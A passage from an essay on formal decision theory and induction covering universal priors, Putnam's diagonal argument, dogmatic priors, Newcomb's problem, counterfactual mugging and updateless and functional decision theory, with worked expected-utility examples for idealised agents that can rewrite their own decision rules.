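One half of Barzdins' lemma, from 1968, is that a few bits can encode many answers. As Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008) state it in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, someone who already knows n can recover the first n answers from a description of log n + c bits, where c is a constant.

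So the commenter was right, and could have made a stronger claim, because the ideal agent learns to predict the device's answers before it gives them. Dai was right too. If the oracle hypothesis had started with any positive weight w, the agent's total loss could never have exceeded log₂(1/w). Because the hypothesis started with zero weight, the loss keeps growing slowly forever. This is the only harm the zero weight does to prediction, and it is hard to see it as a serious handicap.

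The ideal agent can do this only because it has unlimited computing power, since the last program may take longer to halt than any limit one could calculate in advance. The other half of Barzdins' lemma concerns agents that have to finish in a calculable time. For some list of questions of this kind, no such agent can compress the answers below a fixed fraction of their full length. A good computable predictor for a sequence could be used to compress it, so every computable predictor must keep losing, on average, a fixed fraction of a bit per question on that list. A buildable agent would do no better if it gave the oracle hypothesis a weight of one half instead of zero, because it couldn't work out what the hypothesis predicts.

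A zero prior probability does the most harm when another device prints the binary digits of Chaitin's Omega one after another. Omega, defined by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is the probability that a program halts if coin tosses determine its bits. It is a definite number, but its binary digits contain no pattern that a program could exploit. Even the ideal agent's total loss therefore stays within a constant of one bit per digit, which is what it would lose by predicting coin tosses, and after a billion digits it has learned nothing that helps it predict the next one.

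That changes if the agent can also consult the halting device. "Is Omega greater than 0.7?" is a halting question, because a program can run all the others in parallel, add up the probabilities of those that have halted, and halt once the total passes 0.7. The agent can find the digits of Omega by asking a series of such questions. The rule that turns the answers into digits is short and computable, so the mixture contains it. Given those answers, the agent's total loss on the digits can never exceed the length of that rule. The agent therefore uses the device's answers to predict something else, as an agent that believed the device was an oracle would, even though it still gives that belief zero weight.

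The agent may not be mistaken, because any finite record of answers also fits some computable device, such as one with the two numbers built in. A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* asked Dai whether anything besides intuition favoured the human's verdict over the prior's. One answer is that nobody knows whether nature is computable. Sterkenburg finds the assumption that it is hard to evaluate, and cites the statistician Schervish, who joked that as far as he knew nature wasn't under the same computability restrictions as statisticians. It is hard to justify giving zero probability to something one cannot rule out. In this case, though, the agent could be wrong for ever about what kind of thing it was dealing with and still predict almost perfectly. The example therefore supports Dai's claim that such an agent could be highly intelligent as much as his claim that it could not see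 its mistake.

### Why no usable prior is universal

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, showed in 1963 that no computer program can match the ideal agent. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which he took to be aiming at an "optimum" learning machine, according to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Putnam required such a machine to be computable and to eventually learn every computable pattern, and he proved that no machine can meet both requirements.

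For any given predictor, the proof constructs a sequence of bits that the predictor fails to predict. At each step, if the predictor gives a 1 a probability of one half or less, the next bit is a 1. Otherwise it is a 0. The predictor therefore never gives the bit that comes next more than a 50% chance, even though anyone who can compute the predictor can compute the sequence.

The result can be a simple formula, as it is for the random-chance prior from the urn example. After t bits, of which s were 1s, that prior gives a probability of (s + 1)/(t + 2) that the next bit is 1.

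| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequence alternates between 0 and 1. A child would spot the pattern within a dozen bits, but this predictor won't learn it even after a million, because its prior contains only hypotheses on which every bit has the same chance of being a 1. Adding "the bits alternate" to the prior fixes this, but it also creates a different predictor, for which the recipe produces a different sequence.

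Solomonoff's approach, as formalized by the mathematician Leonid Levin, tries to avoid Putnam's argument by loosening the second requirement. It admits hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, without being able to compute how close it is. This wider class does contain a universal member that dominates all the others. Sterkenburg shows why this doesn't solve the problem. A prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and while the estimates of both are still rising, the ratio can move in either direction. A program's estimates can eventually settle on the right prediction, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Anyone who has to act on the prediction must stop somewhere, and if a program can compute when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which Putnam's recipe defeats.

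Advocates of the universal prior often call it a gold standard that real systems can approximate. Sterkenburg thinks this advice has little content, since any computable method counts as an approximation given a suitable choice of machine. Different machines also yield different universal priors, and a natural reply is that the differences disappear in the long run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that someone who relies on computable approximations can't give this reply, because no such approximation has the long-run behaviour of the universal prior.

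The argument from breadth therefore doesn't apply to any agent someone could build. Its prior will miss some computable pattern, perhaps a very simple one, and the agent isn't guaranteed to stay within a fixed distance of every rival.

Putnam's argument also applies to agents that can revise their priors. If such an agent is a program, its procedure for revising is part of that program, so the whole is still a computable predictor, and some sequence defeats it. A revising agent may have fewer blind spots, or blind spots that matter less in its environment, but that would depend on how it revises.

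### A prior that stops the agent from looking

In all these cases, the evidence doesn't depend on what the agent does. If an agent's actions partly determine what evidence it sees, a prior can do lasting damage even if it gives every hypothesis a nonzero probability.

Suppose an agent can either stay where it is, for a reward of 0.1 at every step, or leave. It assigns a 95% probability that leaving yields 0 forever, with no way back, and a 5% probability that leaving yields 1 at every step. In fact, leaving yields 1 at every step.

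EU(stay) = 0.1

EU(leave) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

The agent stays and receives 0.1. Both hypotheses predicted that payment with certainty, so the odds between them remain 19 to 1, and at the next step the agent makes the same calculation and stays again. The less likely hypothesis here starts out 50,000 times more probable than the one-in-a-million hypothesis that overtook its rivals in 20 observations, yet its probability never changes. The agent predicts everything it sees perfectly but forgoes 0.9 at every step.

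The damage depends on the agent's belief that a bad departure would be permanent. If it thought it could leave for one step, earning no reward during that step, and then return, it would expect to lose 0.05 from the trial and gain 0.045 at every later step. With at least two later steps and no discounting, it would try leaving.

Leike and Hutter prove that the universal prior can have the same effect. For any computable policy π, however foolish, they describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else, an outcome they call hell. They then construct a universal prior, the dogmatic prior, that puts most of its weight on that environment. An agent with this prior follows π as long as it expects π to yield a reward above a small threshold ε. While it does so, the hell environment and the normal mixture predict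 the same observations, so the agent's confidence in hell never falls. With ε set at 0.05, the weights are about 95% on the hell environment and 5% on the normal mixture, as in the example.

The construction exploits the dependence on the reference machine. For prediction, the choice of machine makes only a fixed difference. By Leike and Hutter's figures, when ε is 0.05, five extra bits per program would be enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one. But this small change can determine everything the agent ever does. In one of their examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, the dogmatic agent receives a third of the available reward forever, though it would receive half by guessing randomly.

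Staying is the better choice given the agent's probabilities, so the choice itself seems reasonable. We don't usually call people dogmatic for never testing whether a cliff is as dangerous as it looks. If there is a fault, it is in the 95% probability, which nothing supports. The agent has no reason to re-examine that figure because none of its predictions fail. A wider prior would not help, since the dogmatic prior already gives some weight to every computable environment.

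More exploration does help. Leike and Hutter mention a variant of the agent that adds bursts of exploration, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as another remedy. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example, it would pick "leaving pays 1" about once in 20 draws, and would then leave. Both remedies change how the agent chooses actions but leave its prior unchanged. They also carry risks. Leike and Hutter point out that their exploring agent has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and an agent whose 95% was well founded would probably do worse by exploring. An agent with a long enough horizon learns to act well without added exploration only if every situation can recur, so that no mistake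 is permanent.

### Who sets the test

It is tempting to say that the agent that stays is not very capable, so it is no example of a capable agent with an uncorrectable prior. Legg and Hutter's formal measure shows what this judgement involves. Leike and Hutter write the measure as

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V_ν(π)

where the sum runs over all the environments ν in the mixture, V_ν(π) is the value of policy π in ν, and w_ν is the environment's weight in a universal prior. That prior belongs to whoever is measuring, and it needn't be the agent's.

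Two examiners might consider only the two environments in the example but weight them differently. One gives 95% of the weight to the environment where leaving earns no reward. Staying then scores 0.1 and leaving 0.05, so this examiner ranks the agent that stays as more intelligent. The other weights the environments equally, so staying still scores 0.1 but leaving scores 0.5, and the ranking reverses. The examiners agree on the reward each policy earns in each environment and disagree only about how much each environment should count.

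Leike and Hutter prove that this disagreement can be arbitrarily large. AIXI gets the top score only when it shares its examiner's machine. For any fixed examiner's machine, a version of AIXI with a dogmatic prior based on a different machine scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. For any fixed AIXI agent, some examiner would give it a score of almost 0 and another policy a score of almost 1. And for every computable policy, including doing nothing, some examiner would score it arbitrarily close to the best.

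Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that might avoid the dependence on weights, but every policy meets it, including AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy qualifies because for each one there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes any departure.

Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their results unnatural, and they discuss an attempt by the physicist Markus Müller to avoid an arbitrary choice by identifying a natural machine. Müller looked for a stable ranking of machines based on how easily they can imitate each other, and found that none exists. One can instead require that the chosen machine be easy to imitate on some standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard.

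So whether an agent counts as "capable despite a bad prior" depends on who is measuring. The reward an agent earns in its actual environment, however, is the same whoever measures it. People who build or employ an agent also usually have some idea of the range of environments they care about, and an agent whose prior fits that range badly does worse across it than it could. The open question is what might lead the agent, or anyone else, to replace the prior when conditioning won't.

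### Changing a prior from outside

Three accounts of how people treat their priors describe something other than conditioning. In each case, would a wider prior have produced the same result?

The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler object in *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling* (2008) that Bayesian theory explains how to use a prior but not where a reasonable one would come from. If the possibilities an agent considers already include all the evidence it will ever receive, no evidence is left to base the prior on. Schmeidler's example compares a coin that has been tossed many times, landing heads about half the time, with a coin that has never been tossed. A Bayesian might give heads a probability of 50% for both, but only the first figure is based on evidence from tosses.

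A wider prior can capture part of this difference. If the agent spreads its weight evenly over all possible chances of heads for the untested coin, ten heads in a row raise its probability of another from 1/2 to 11/12, while its probability for the well-tested coin stays near 1/2. But the even spread also needs grounds, as would the weights in any wider prior. In the example of staying and leaving, asking for grounds could change what someone does. If they found that the 95% was based on nothing, they might stop acting on it even though no prediction had ever failed. The same discovery would not change what an expected-utility maximiser does, because its calculation treats a baseless 95% just like a well-founded one.

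*Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, starts from the practice of data analysis. A Bayesian statistician fits a model, uses it to simulate new data, and compares the simulations with the real data. If they clearly differ, she changes the model, including its prior. Gelman and Shalizi argue that this model checking is not conditioning, and that it accounts for much of what makes Bayesian statistics work.

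Suppose an agent's prior allows only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 40% of the time and one that is fair, and gives each a probability of one half. The coin then lands heads 90 times in 100. Conditioning raises the agent's probability for "fair" to more than 99.99999%, because the alternative fits even worse, and the agent still predicts heads with a probability of about one half. Simulating sets of 100 tosses from the agent's model and comparing them with the data would reveal the problem. A fair coin would give 90 or more heads in fewer than one in 10¹⁶ sets, so practically none of the simulations would resemble the data.

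Here a wider prior would have worked just as well. If the agent had spread its weight evenly over all chances of heads, it would put the probability of another head at 91/102, or 89%. But it's hard to know beforehand how wide the prior should be. The evenly spread prior can't detect alternating bits, and by Putnam's argument no computable prior is wide enough for every pattern. A check can show that everything on the list fits badly, even if the right alternative isn't on it. The statistician then has to think of something better. Checks can miss problems too, because they only compare predictions with data, and the agent that stays would pass every one of them.

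Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) discusses how an agent should respond when it becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent previously had no opinion about this possibility, which is different from giving it a low or zero probability. Bradley proposes, roughly, that the agent should assign the new possibility a probability and keep the ratios among the old ones the same. For example, after the rattle, the pump-keeper gives 0.60 to "worn" and 0.40 to "sound". A mechanic then mentions that pumps can also get blocked. If the pump-keeper gives "blocked" a probability of 0.25, the other two fall to 0.45 and 0.30, which keeps their ratio at three to two. The rule doesn't determine the 0.25, which has to come from the agent's judgement.

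The pump-keeper could have reserved some weight for "something else" from the start. That would have kept it from being too sure of the other two hypotheses, but it could not have learned much about the reserved one, because "something else" doesn't determine how probable a rattle is. The ideal agent with the universal prior would have had nothing to add, since its mixture already includes every computable way that a pump might behave. An agent with limited resources can't go through all those programs, so it can come across a hypothesis it hadn't considered, and conditioning has no step for adding one.

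Any agent that revises its prior could also, in principle, have made the same predictions by starting with a wider prior and only conditioning on what it observed. Sterkenburg notes that predictors correspond to priors. If a rule turns past observations into probabilities for the next one, and never gives a possible observation zero probability, then multiplying its successive predictions together yields a prior that gives exactly the same predictions by conditioning alone. The rule could be a statistician's whole career of fitting, checking and rethinking, provided that what she does depends only on what she has observed.

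This means that any record of good predictions could also have come from an agent that doesn't revise. This helps a designer much less, because somebody has to specify the twin's prior before the observations come in. They could write out what the revising agent would conclude from every possible history, but that is infeasible for all but very short inquiries. Otherwise they need a program that works out those conclusions as they come up, and the only practical program for that may be the revising agent itself.

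## When a decision rule recommends its own replacement

An expected-utility maximiser that can rewrite itself uses its current decision rule to evaluate any new one. Even by its own standard, causal decision theory sometimes recommends a replacement, because other agents may act on a prediction of what this agent will do.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in such cases has already forecast the choice. She put the $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She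 has since gone away.

Let each dollar count as one unit of utility. An agent that uses evidential decision theory asks what it should expect on learning that it had made each choice:

EU(B only) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(both) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

It takes only box B. An agent that uses causal decision theory asks what each choice would bring about, and no choice can now change what is in the box. If p is its probability that the million is there, then

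EU(B only) = p × 1,000,000

EU(both) = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal agent takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this, in which case the agent leaves with only $1,000.

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly that accurate. With these prizes, the evidential agent prefers box B alone as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, stress that such problems need only partial prediction. They mention an AI system dealing with its programmers, who understand it well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

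### Rewriting before and after the prediction

Suppose a causal agent hears about the boxes on Monday morning. The predictor will examine its program at noon and fill the boxes, and the agent will choose on Tuesday. It can rewrite its program whenever it likes. On Monday morning it reasons as follows:

1. What the agent does now will determine which program the predictor finds at noon, so it will also affect her prediction.
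2. If the agent keeps its decision rule, it will take both boxes on Tuesday. The predictor will probably foresee this, so keeping the rule is worth $11,000.
3. If the agent installs a rule that takes only box B, she will probably foresee that instead, so the rewrite is worth $990,000.
4. The rewrite scores higher, so the agent installs the new rule.

These figures match the evidential agent's, but the causal agent reached them using only causal reasoning. It would pay up to $979,000 for the chance to rewrite itself.

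If the agent first hears about the boxes at one o'clock, it keeps the rule it has, because box B is already full or empty. A new rule would make the agent leave $1,000 behind on Tuesday without changing what is in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares make the general point that, by the standards of causal decision theory, an agent should stop using the theory in future dilemmas but keep using it in any that are already under way.

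The rewrite on Monday morning is a self-approved change, and nothing in the calculation implies that the present rule is mistaken. The agent could have got the same result by signing a contract that fined it $5,000 for touching box A. Yudkowsky and Soares use such commitments to distinguish Newcomb's problem from cases like the one about coffee and the gene for heart disease. A causal agent would gladly bind itself in advance to take one box, but it would see no point in binding itself to give up coffee, because no promise can affect its genes.

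### A successor with a date in it

A causal agent that expected many such problems would write a successor that takes only box B when the prediction depends on the program as it stands after the rewrite, and takes both boxes otherwise. By the agent's own calculation, this is the best program. Dai calls the successor XDT, but it is more commonly called son-of-CDT, from the usual abbreviation of causal decision theory. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the instant of the rewrite as having "magical significance" for the new agent.

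For example, suppose one predictor examines the agent on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and a second predictor examines it on Wednesday. On Thursday it faces two pairs of boxes that look identical. It takes only box B from the second predictor's pair and both boxes from the first predictor's. If the first predictor foresaw the rewrite and everything the successor would do, she left her box B empty, and the successor gets $1,000 from her. The agent could not have prevented this on Tuesday, because nothing it did then could change what she had seen on Monday.

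An agent that follows causal decision theory also has reason to replace its decision rule if it expects to be copied. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the causal agent thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. It therefore defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. If the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, it will install a program that cooperates with its copies, and each will get 2. If the copy already exists, the agent will install a program that defects.

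The dividing line can cost an agent a lot of money. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a researcher who has obtained an agent's source code and can predict what it will do. He can release a virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays him $100 million within a day. The virus would hurt him too, so he releases it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Suppose he got the code on Monday and bases his forecast only on that code, and the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday. The rewrite cannot affect his forecast. It can only determine how the agent responds if he releases the virus, and paying would then save at least $50 million. The agent therefore writes a successor that pays. The researcher can predict this from the code, so he releases the virus. He would have had no reason to threaten an agent that was certain to refuse.

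Dai distinguishes this sort of change from improving a decision rule by philosophical reasoning. Someone who works out what is wrong with a rule can correct the fault wherever it occurs. If taking both boxes is a mistake, it is presumably because the prediction matches the choice so reliably, and this is just as true of the predictor who came on Monday. The causal agent had a much narrower reason to change. Rewriting itself on Tuesday would have good effects from then on, but this gave it no reason to choose differently with the boxes from Monday.

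The successor is also stuck, because it has no reason to change its rule again. Suppose that on Friday it considers a second rewrite, which would make it take one box even when the predictor examined it before Tuesday. It has to judge the rewrite by its present rule, which treats those predictions as fixed, so the change looks like a way to lose $1,000. With later predictors, it already acts as it would choose to. According to Arbital, any agents it builds will have the same special moment. A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* offers this agent as a simple model of a system that seems able to philosophise but fails in some cases. The agent discovers that it does better by being "rationally irrational", but only in a limited sense.

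Even so, an expected-utility maximiser isn't confined to its first decision rule, and its successor may be nearly as capable as an agent without the flaw. If the agent rewrites itself on its first day, most of the predictions it faces will come afterwards. The exceptions are predictions based on its original program or on knowledge of its designers. It is also disputed whether the remaining flaw is a mistake, because many philosophers think that taking both of Monday's boxes is right.

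### Counterfactual mugging

In the original Newcomb's problem, the evidential agent has no reason to replace its decision rule. Both kinds of agent run into trouble in a different thought experiment, which a reader gave Dai as a case where updating by Bayes' rule is a mistake.

Vladimir Nesov described the problem on LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). It involves Omega, the usual name there for a perfectly honest being that predicts people's choices. In this version, which swaps the sides of Nesov's coin, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent learns all this after the coin has landed heads, and it will never meet Omega again.

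Looked at from before the toss, the two policies are worth

EU(pay on heads) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

EU(refuse on heads) = 0

Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Its utilities haven't changed, and it has found no error in its earlier probability of one half. It has conditioned on the result, which removed the tails branch from its expected-utility calculation. The causal and evidential agents now make the same calculation, and both refuse. Yet LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. Nesov notes that an agent with advance notice could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay, but this agent heard about the offer too late to do so.

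A large group of agents that condition and then maximise would average nothing from such offers, while agents that pay would average $4,950. The first group does worse because of what it learns, even though everything it learns is true. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same oddity in a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B only if she expects the agent to take only box B when it sees both boxes full. An evidential agent that could see the million would take both boxes, so it almost always finds box B empty, and it would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what the boxes contain.

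Why does conditioning do no harm in ordinary cases? The agent with the water pump could also have chosen a policy before listening for a rattle. By the prior it started with, there are four to compare:

| Policy | Expected utility before listening |
| --- | --- |
| Always run the pump | 0.80 × 10 = 8 |
| Always replace it | 6 |
| Replace it after a rattle, otherwise run it | 0.30 × 6 + 0.68 × 10 = 8.6 |
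| Run it after a rattle, otherwise replace it | 0.12 × 10 + 0.70 × 6 = 5.4 |

The best policy is to replace the pump after a rattle, and an agent that waits, conditions on what it hears and then maximises does the same. The two methods agree because what the agent would do after a rattle doesn't affect what happens if the pump is quiet, so once it hears a rattle it can ignore the quiet possibilities. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent would do on heads determines what it receives on tails, so if it ignored the tails branch after seeing heads, it would be ignoring an effect of its own policy.

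An agent can pay Omega the $100 while being certain that the coin landed heads, and could accept a bet on heads at any odds as it does so. One reader of *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* suggested for this reason that the problem was "naive updating", and another asked why one failure should lead anyone to give up updating altogether. Both had a point. The example counts against calculating expected utility from conditioned probabilities alone, but it gives no reason to doubt those probabilities, so any fault lies in the decision rule.

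Many people find it absurd to pay for a prize they already know they have missed. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* offered a more everyday case, in which a neighbour buys you a $100 lottery ticket while you are out. Only two tickets are left, one of which will win $10,000, and he picks the other. When he asks for his $100 back, most people would feel they owed it to him. Others replied that repaying him would be an investment in a friendship, and that the neighbour, unlike Omega, hadn't made the prize depend on whether you would have repaid him. These differences could explain why repaying the neighbour seems natural, but they don't change the expected value of Omega's offer.

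### Choosing the policy first

Updateless decision theory turns the comparison of policies into a decision rule. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own source code and a string X of all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. A policy f is a complete table that gives an output for every possible X. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes its value as

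EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over possible courses of events E, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E on the supposition that it follows f. The agent finds the policy with the highest value before it uses any input. It then receives X and looks up the corresponding output.

Evidence still affects what such an agent does, since the table can have different outputs for a rattle and for silence. But the agent never recalculates the value of its policies using probabilities conditioned on that evidence. In counterfactual mugging, "pay on heads" has the highest expected value, $4,950, so the agent pays on heads. *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains this using two universes, one for heads and one for tails, which have equal weight and are both affected by the decision.

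A causal agent could have got most of this by rewriting itself in time. If it foresees offers like Omega's, it will write a successor that pays, provided that Omega makes its prediction after the rewrite and the agent doesn't yet know how the coin landed. The successor will judge such offers by the probabilities the original agent held at the time of the rewrite, whereas an updateless agent judges them by the prior it started from and so doesn't need to foresee them.

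This makes the prior more important than ever. One of Nesov's readers imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *not* have paid Omega. If the agent thinks it will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is the better policy as long as

4,950 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p

which means that p has to be below about 0.33. Some readers answered that the story says Omega is really there, whereas No-mega is a mere possibility. But an updateless agent cannot set No-mega aside just because it has now met Omega. It has to ask how much weight No-mega had in its prior. An agent that gives up conditioning in this way has replaced one foundational principle, and relies more heavily on another that it has no better means of checking.

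Functional decision theory is a close relative. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a general replacement for the causal and evidential theories, and count Dai's 2009 post among its predecessors. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and asks which output would lead to the best result. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor has in effect already run the agent's decision function, so when the agent imagines a different output, it also imagines a different prediction. A gene doesn't run the function, so the agent treats the gene as fixed.

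The next table compares the three theories. In the last row, a driver finds the agent dying in the desert. She offers it a ride into town in return for $1,000 on arrival, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether it means to pay. Once it is safely in town, the agent must decide whether to pay.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | Box B only | Box B only |
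| Coffee and the gene | Drink | Abstain | Drink |
| Both boxes visibly full | Both boxes | Both boxes | Box B only |
| Ride out of the desert | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

In the last two problems, causal and evidential agents both wish they had bound themselves beforehand. So evidential decision theory, like causal decision theory, can recommend its own replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, as far as they know, functional decision theory never does this in problems they regard as fair.

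Their theory has a serious gap, which they acknowledge. A mathematical function has only one output for a given input, so an agent that asks what would happen if its function gave another output is reasoning about something impossible, like a world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason about impossibilities like this. People seem to manage it informally when they think about others who are trying to predict them, but an agent can't install a rule until someone has specified it.

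*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping that theory's recommendations without adopting a new decision theory. On this view, someone who pays Omega is cooperating with her past self, who would have wanted her to pay, much as people do when they keep promises. This may make paying easier to accept. But unless an agent already valued cooperating with its past self, it would have refused under its old decision rule, so if it comes to pay, it has still revised that rule.

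### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Defenders of causal decision theory know the objection that one-boxers end up richer. In his 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?", the philosopher David Lewis replied that the predictor had arranged to reward irrationality. By the time a two-boxer chooses, the million is almost certainly not there, and if it isn't, she would get nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

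Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone can always devise a problem that rewards a bad rule, such as "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could enrich agents who follow this rule and punish all others, but no one would adopt the rule for that reason. That predictor rewards agents for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays everyone she expects to leave box A, however they decide. Newcomb's problem is therefore fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, which requires that the agent's beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend only on what the agent does in that problem.

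They have no exact definition of fairness, and they give an example of why it is hard to define. Suppose someone punishes any player who acts as a copy of a functional decision theory agent does. An agent that follows functional decision theory always loses this game, while one that follows causal decision theory might win. The game looks unfair, even though the punishment depends only on what each player does.

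The two sides compare different pairs of agents. If two agents both face a full box B, the one who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 and the one who takes only box B gets $1,000,000. If box B is empty for both, the two-boxer gets $1,000 and the one-boxer gets nothing, so the two-boxer is ahead by $1,000 either way. If instead two agents face the same predictor, the one-boxer can expect to be ahead by $979,000. The two sides disagree about which comparison matters, and more facts about the money won't settle that. Causal decision theorists think the first matters, because an agent can only choose among the options it actually has. Their opponents think the second matters, because what is in the box depends on what sort of agent is choosing.

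Some other arguments against causal decision theory don't involve a reward for one-boxing. In one from Yudkowsky and Soares, Death has perfectly predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for him there. The man values his life at $1,000,000. For $1, he can buy a random coin that even Death can't predict, and letting it decide where he goes would give him a 50% chance of living. A causal agent in his position turns the coin down, even though it knows that Death will be in whichever city it chooses. It holds its beliefs about Death's location fixed when it evaluates each city, so the city where it thinks Death is less likely to be seems to offer at least an even chance of survival without the coin.

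*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses a related challenge from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The simplest argument for taking both boxes relies on the principle that nobody should choose an act while knowing that a specific alternative would have left them better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single choices also supports it for sequences of choices, and that causal decision theory violates it for sequences. If he is right, a causal decision theorist needs a reason to accept the principle for single choices but not for sequences.

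Functional decision theory also gives embarrassing recommendations in some cases. In one that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a blackmailer has a computer program that demands $1,000 from an agent and, if the agent refuses, publishes a secret, which costs the agent $1,000,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. An agent that always pays loses $1,000 every time, while one that always refuses loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing, even to an agent that has received the demand and knows that the blackmailer has made her rare mistake, so that paying $1,000 would save it $1,000,000.

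Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result because it is good to be the kind of agent that acts this way. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion, identifies their underlying standard as the view that a pattern of behaviour is rational if having it is good for the agent. The critic holds that two-boxing is rational even though one-boxers end up richer. In the blackmail case, it is hard to see why an agent that can still save itself $999,000 should be guided by how well its policy does in situations it knows it isn't in.

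### Making oneself irrational

A causal decision theorist could grant that an agent should rewrite itself and still deny that its old rule was mistaken. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational. Parfit concluded that a theory of rationality can imply that people should make themselves irrational, or even stop believing the theory, without being false.

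On this view, the causal agent that rewrites itself on Monday morning is like someone who takes a drug that will make them irrational. The rewrite is rational, even though it will lead the agent to act irrationally on Tuesday by leaving $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares report that at least two causal decision theorists, Burgess and Joyce, accept the resulting inconsistency over time.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of rational action endorses. They think a theory that recommends abandoning it as soon as possible deserves credit for exposing its own flaws, but is a poor candidate for the correct theory. They also object that binding oneself takes foresight, may cost money, and has to be repeated for each kind of problem the agent hadn't anticipated, so an agent who could act well without these preparations would be better off.

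The practical complaint is sound, but it doesn't refute Parfit. It shows that using causal decision theory can leave an agent worse off, which he could grant, since he separates which acts are rational from which dispositions are useful. The reason not to treat the rewrite like Parfit's drug is that it changes little else. Parfit's man is useless for most purposes until the drug wears off, whereas the causal agent's successor handles pumps, coffee and nearly everything else as its parent did. It differs only where others are predicting it, and calling it irrational in those cases assumes that causal decision theory was right about them.

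The disagreement affects how we interpret Dai's puzzle, though the agent's program and earnings are the same either way. If Parfit's distinction applies, the causal agent's original decision rule was never mistaken. The agent saw that a different rule would be useful and installed it, and its later refusal to take only one box from Monday's predictor is correct. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the agent corrected its behaviour in most cases without recognising the underlying mistake, so the remaining cases went uncorrected.

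### By whose standard does the agent lose?

A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* doubted that losing money makes an agent wrong, since money might not be its goal. The reply was that the loss comes from false expectations. That doesn't help here, because neither agent has false expectations. The causal agent knows that it will probably find box B empty, and the agent that refuses Omega knows how the coin landed.

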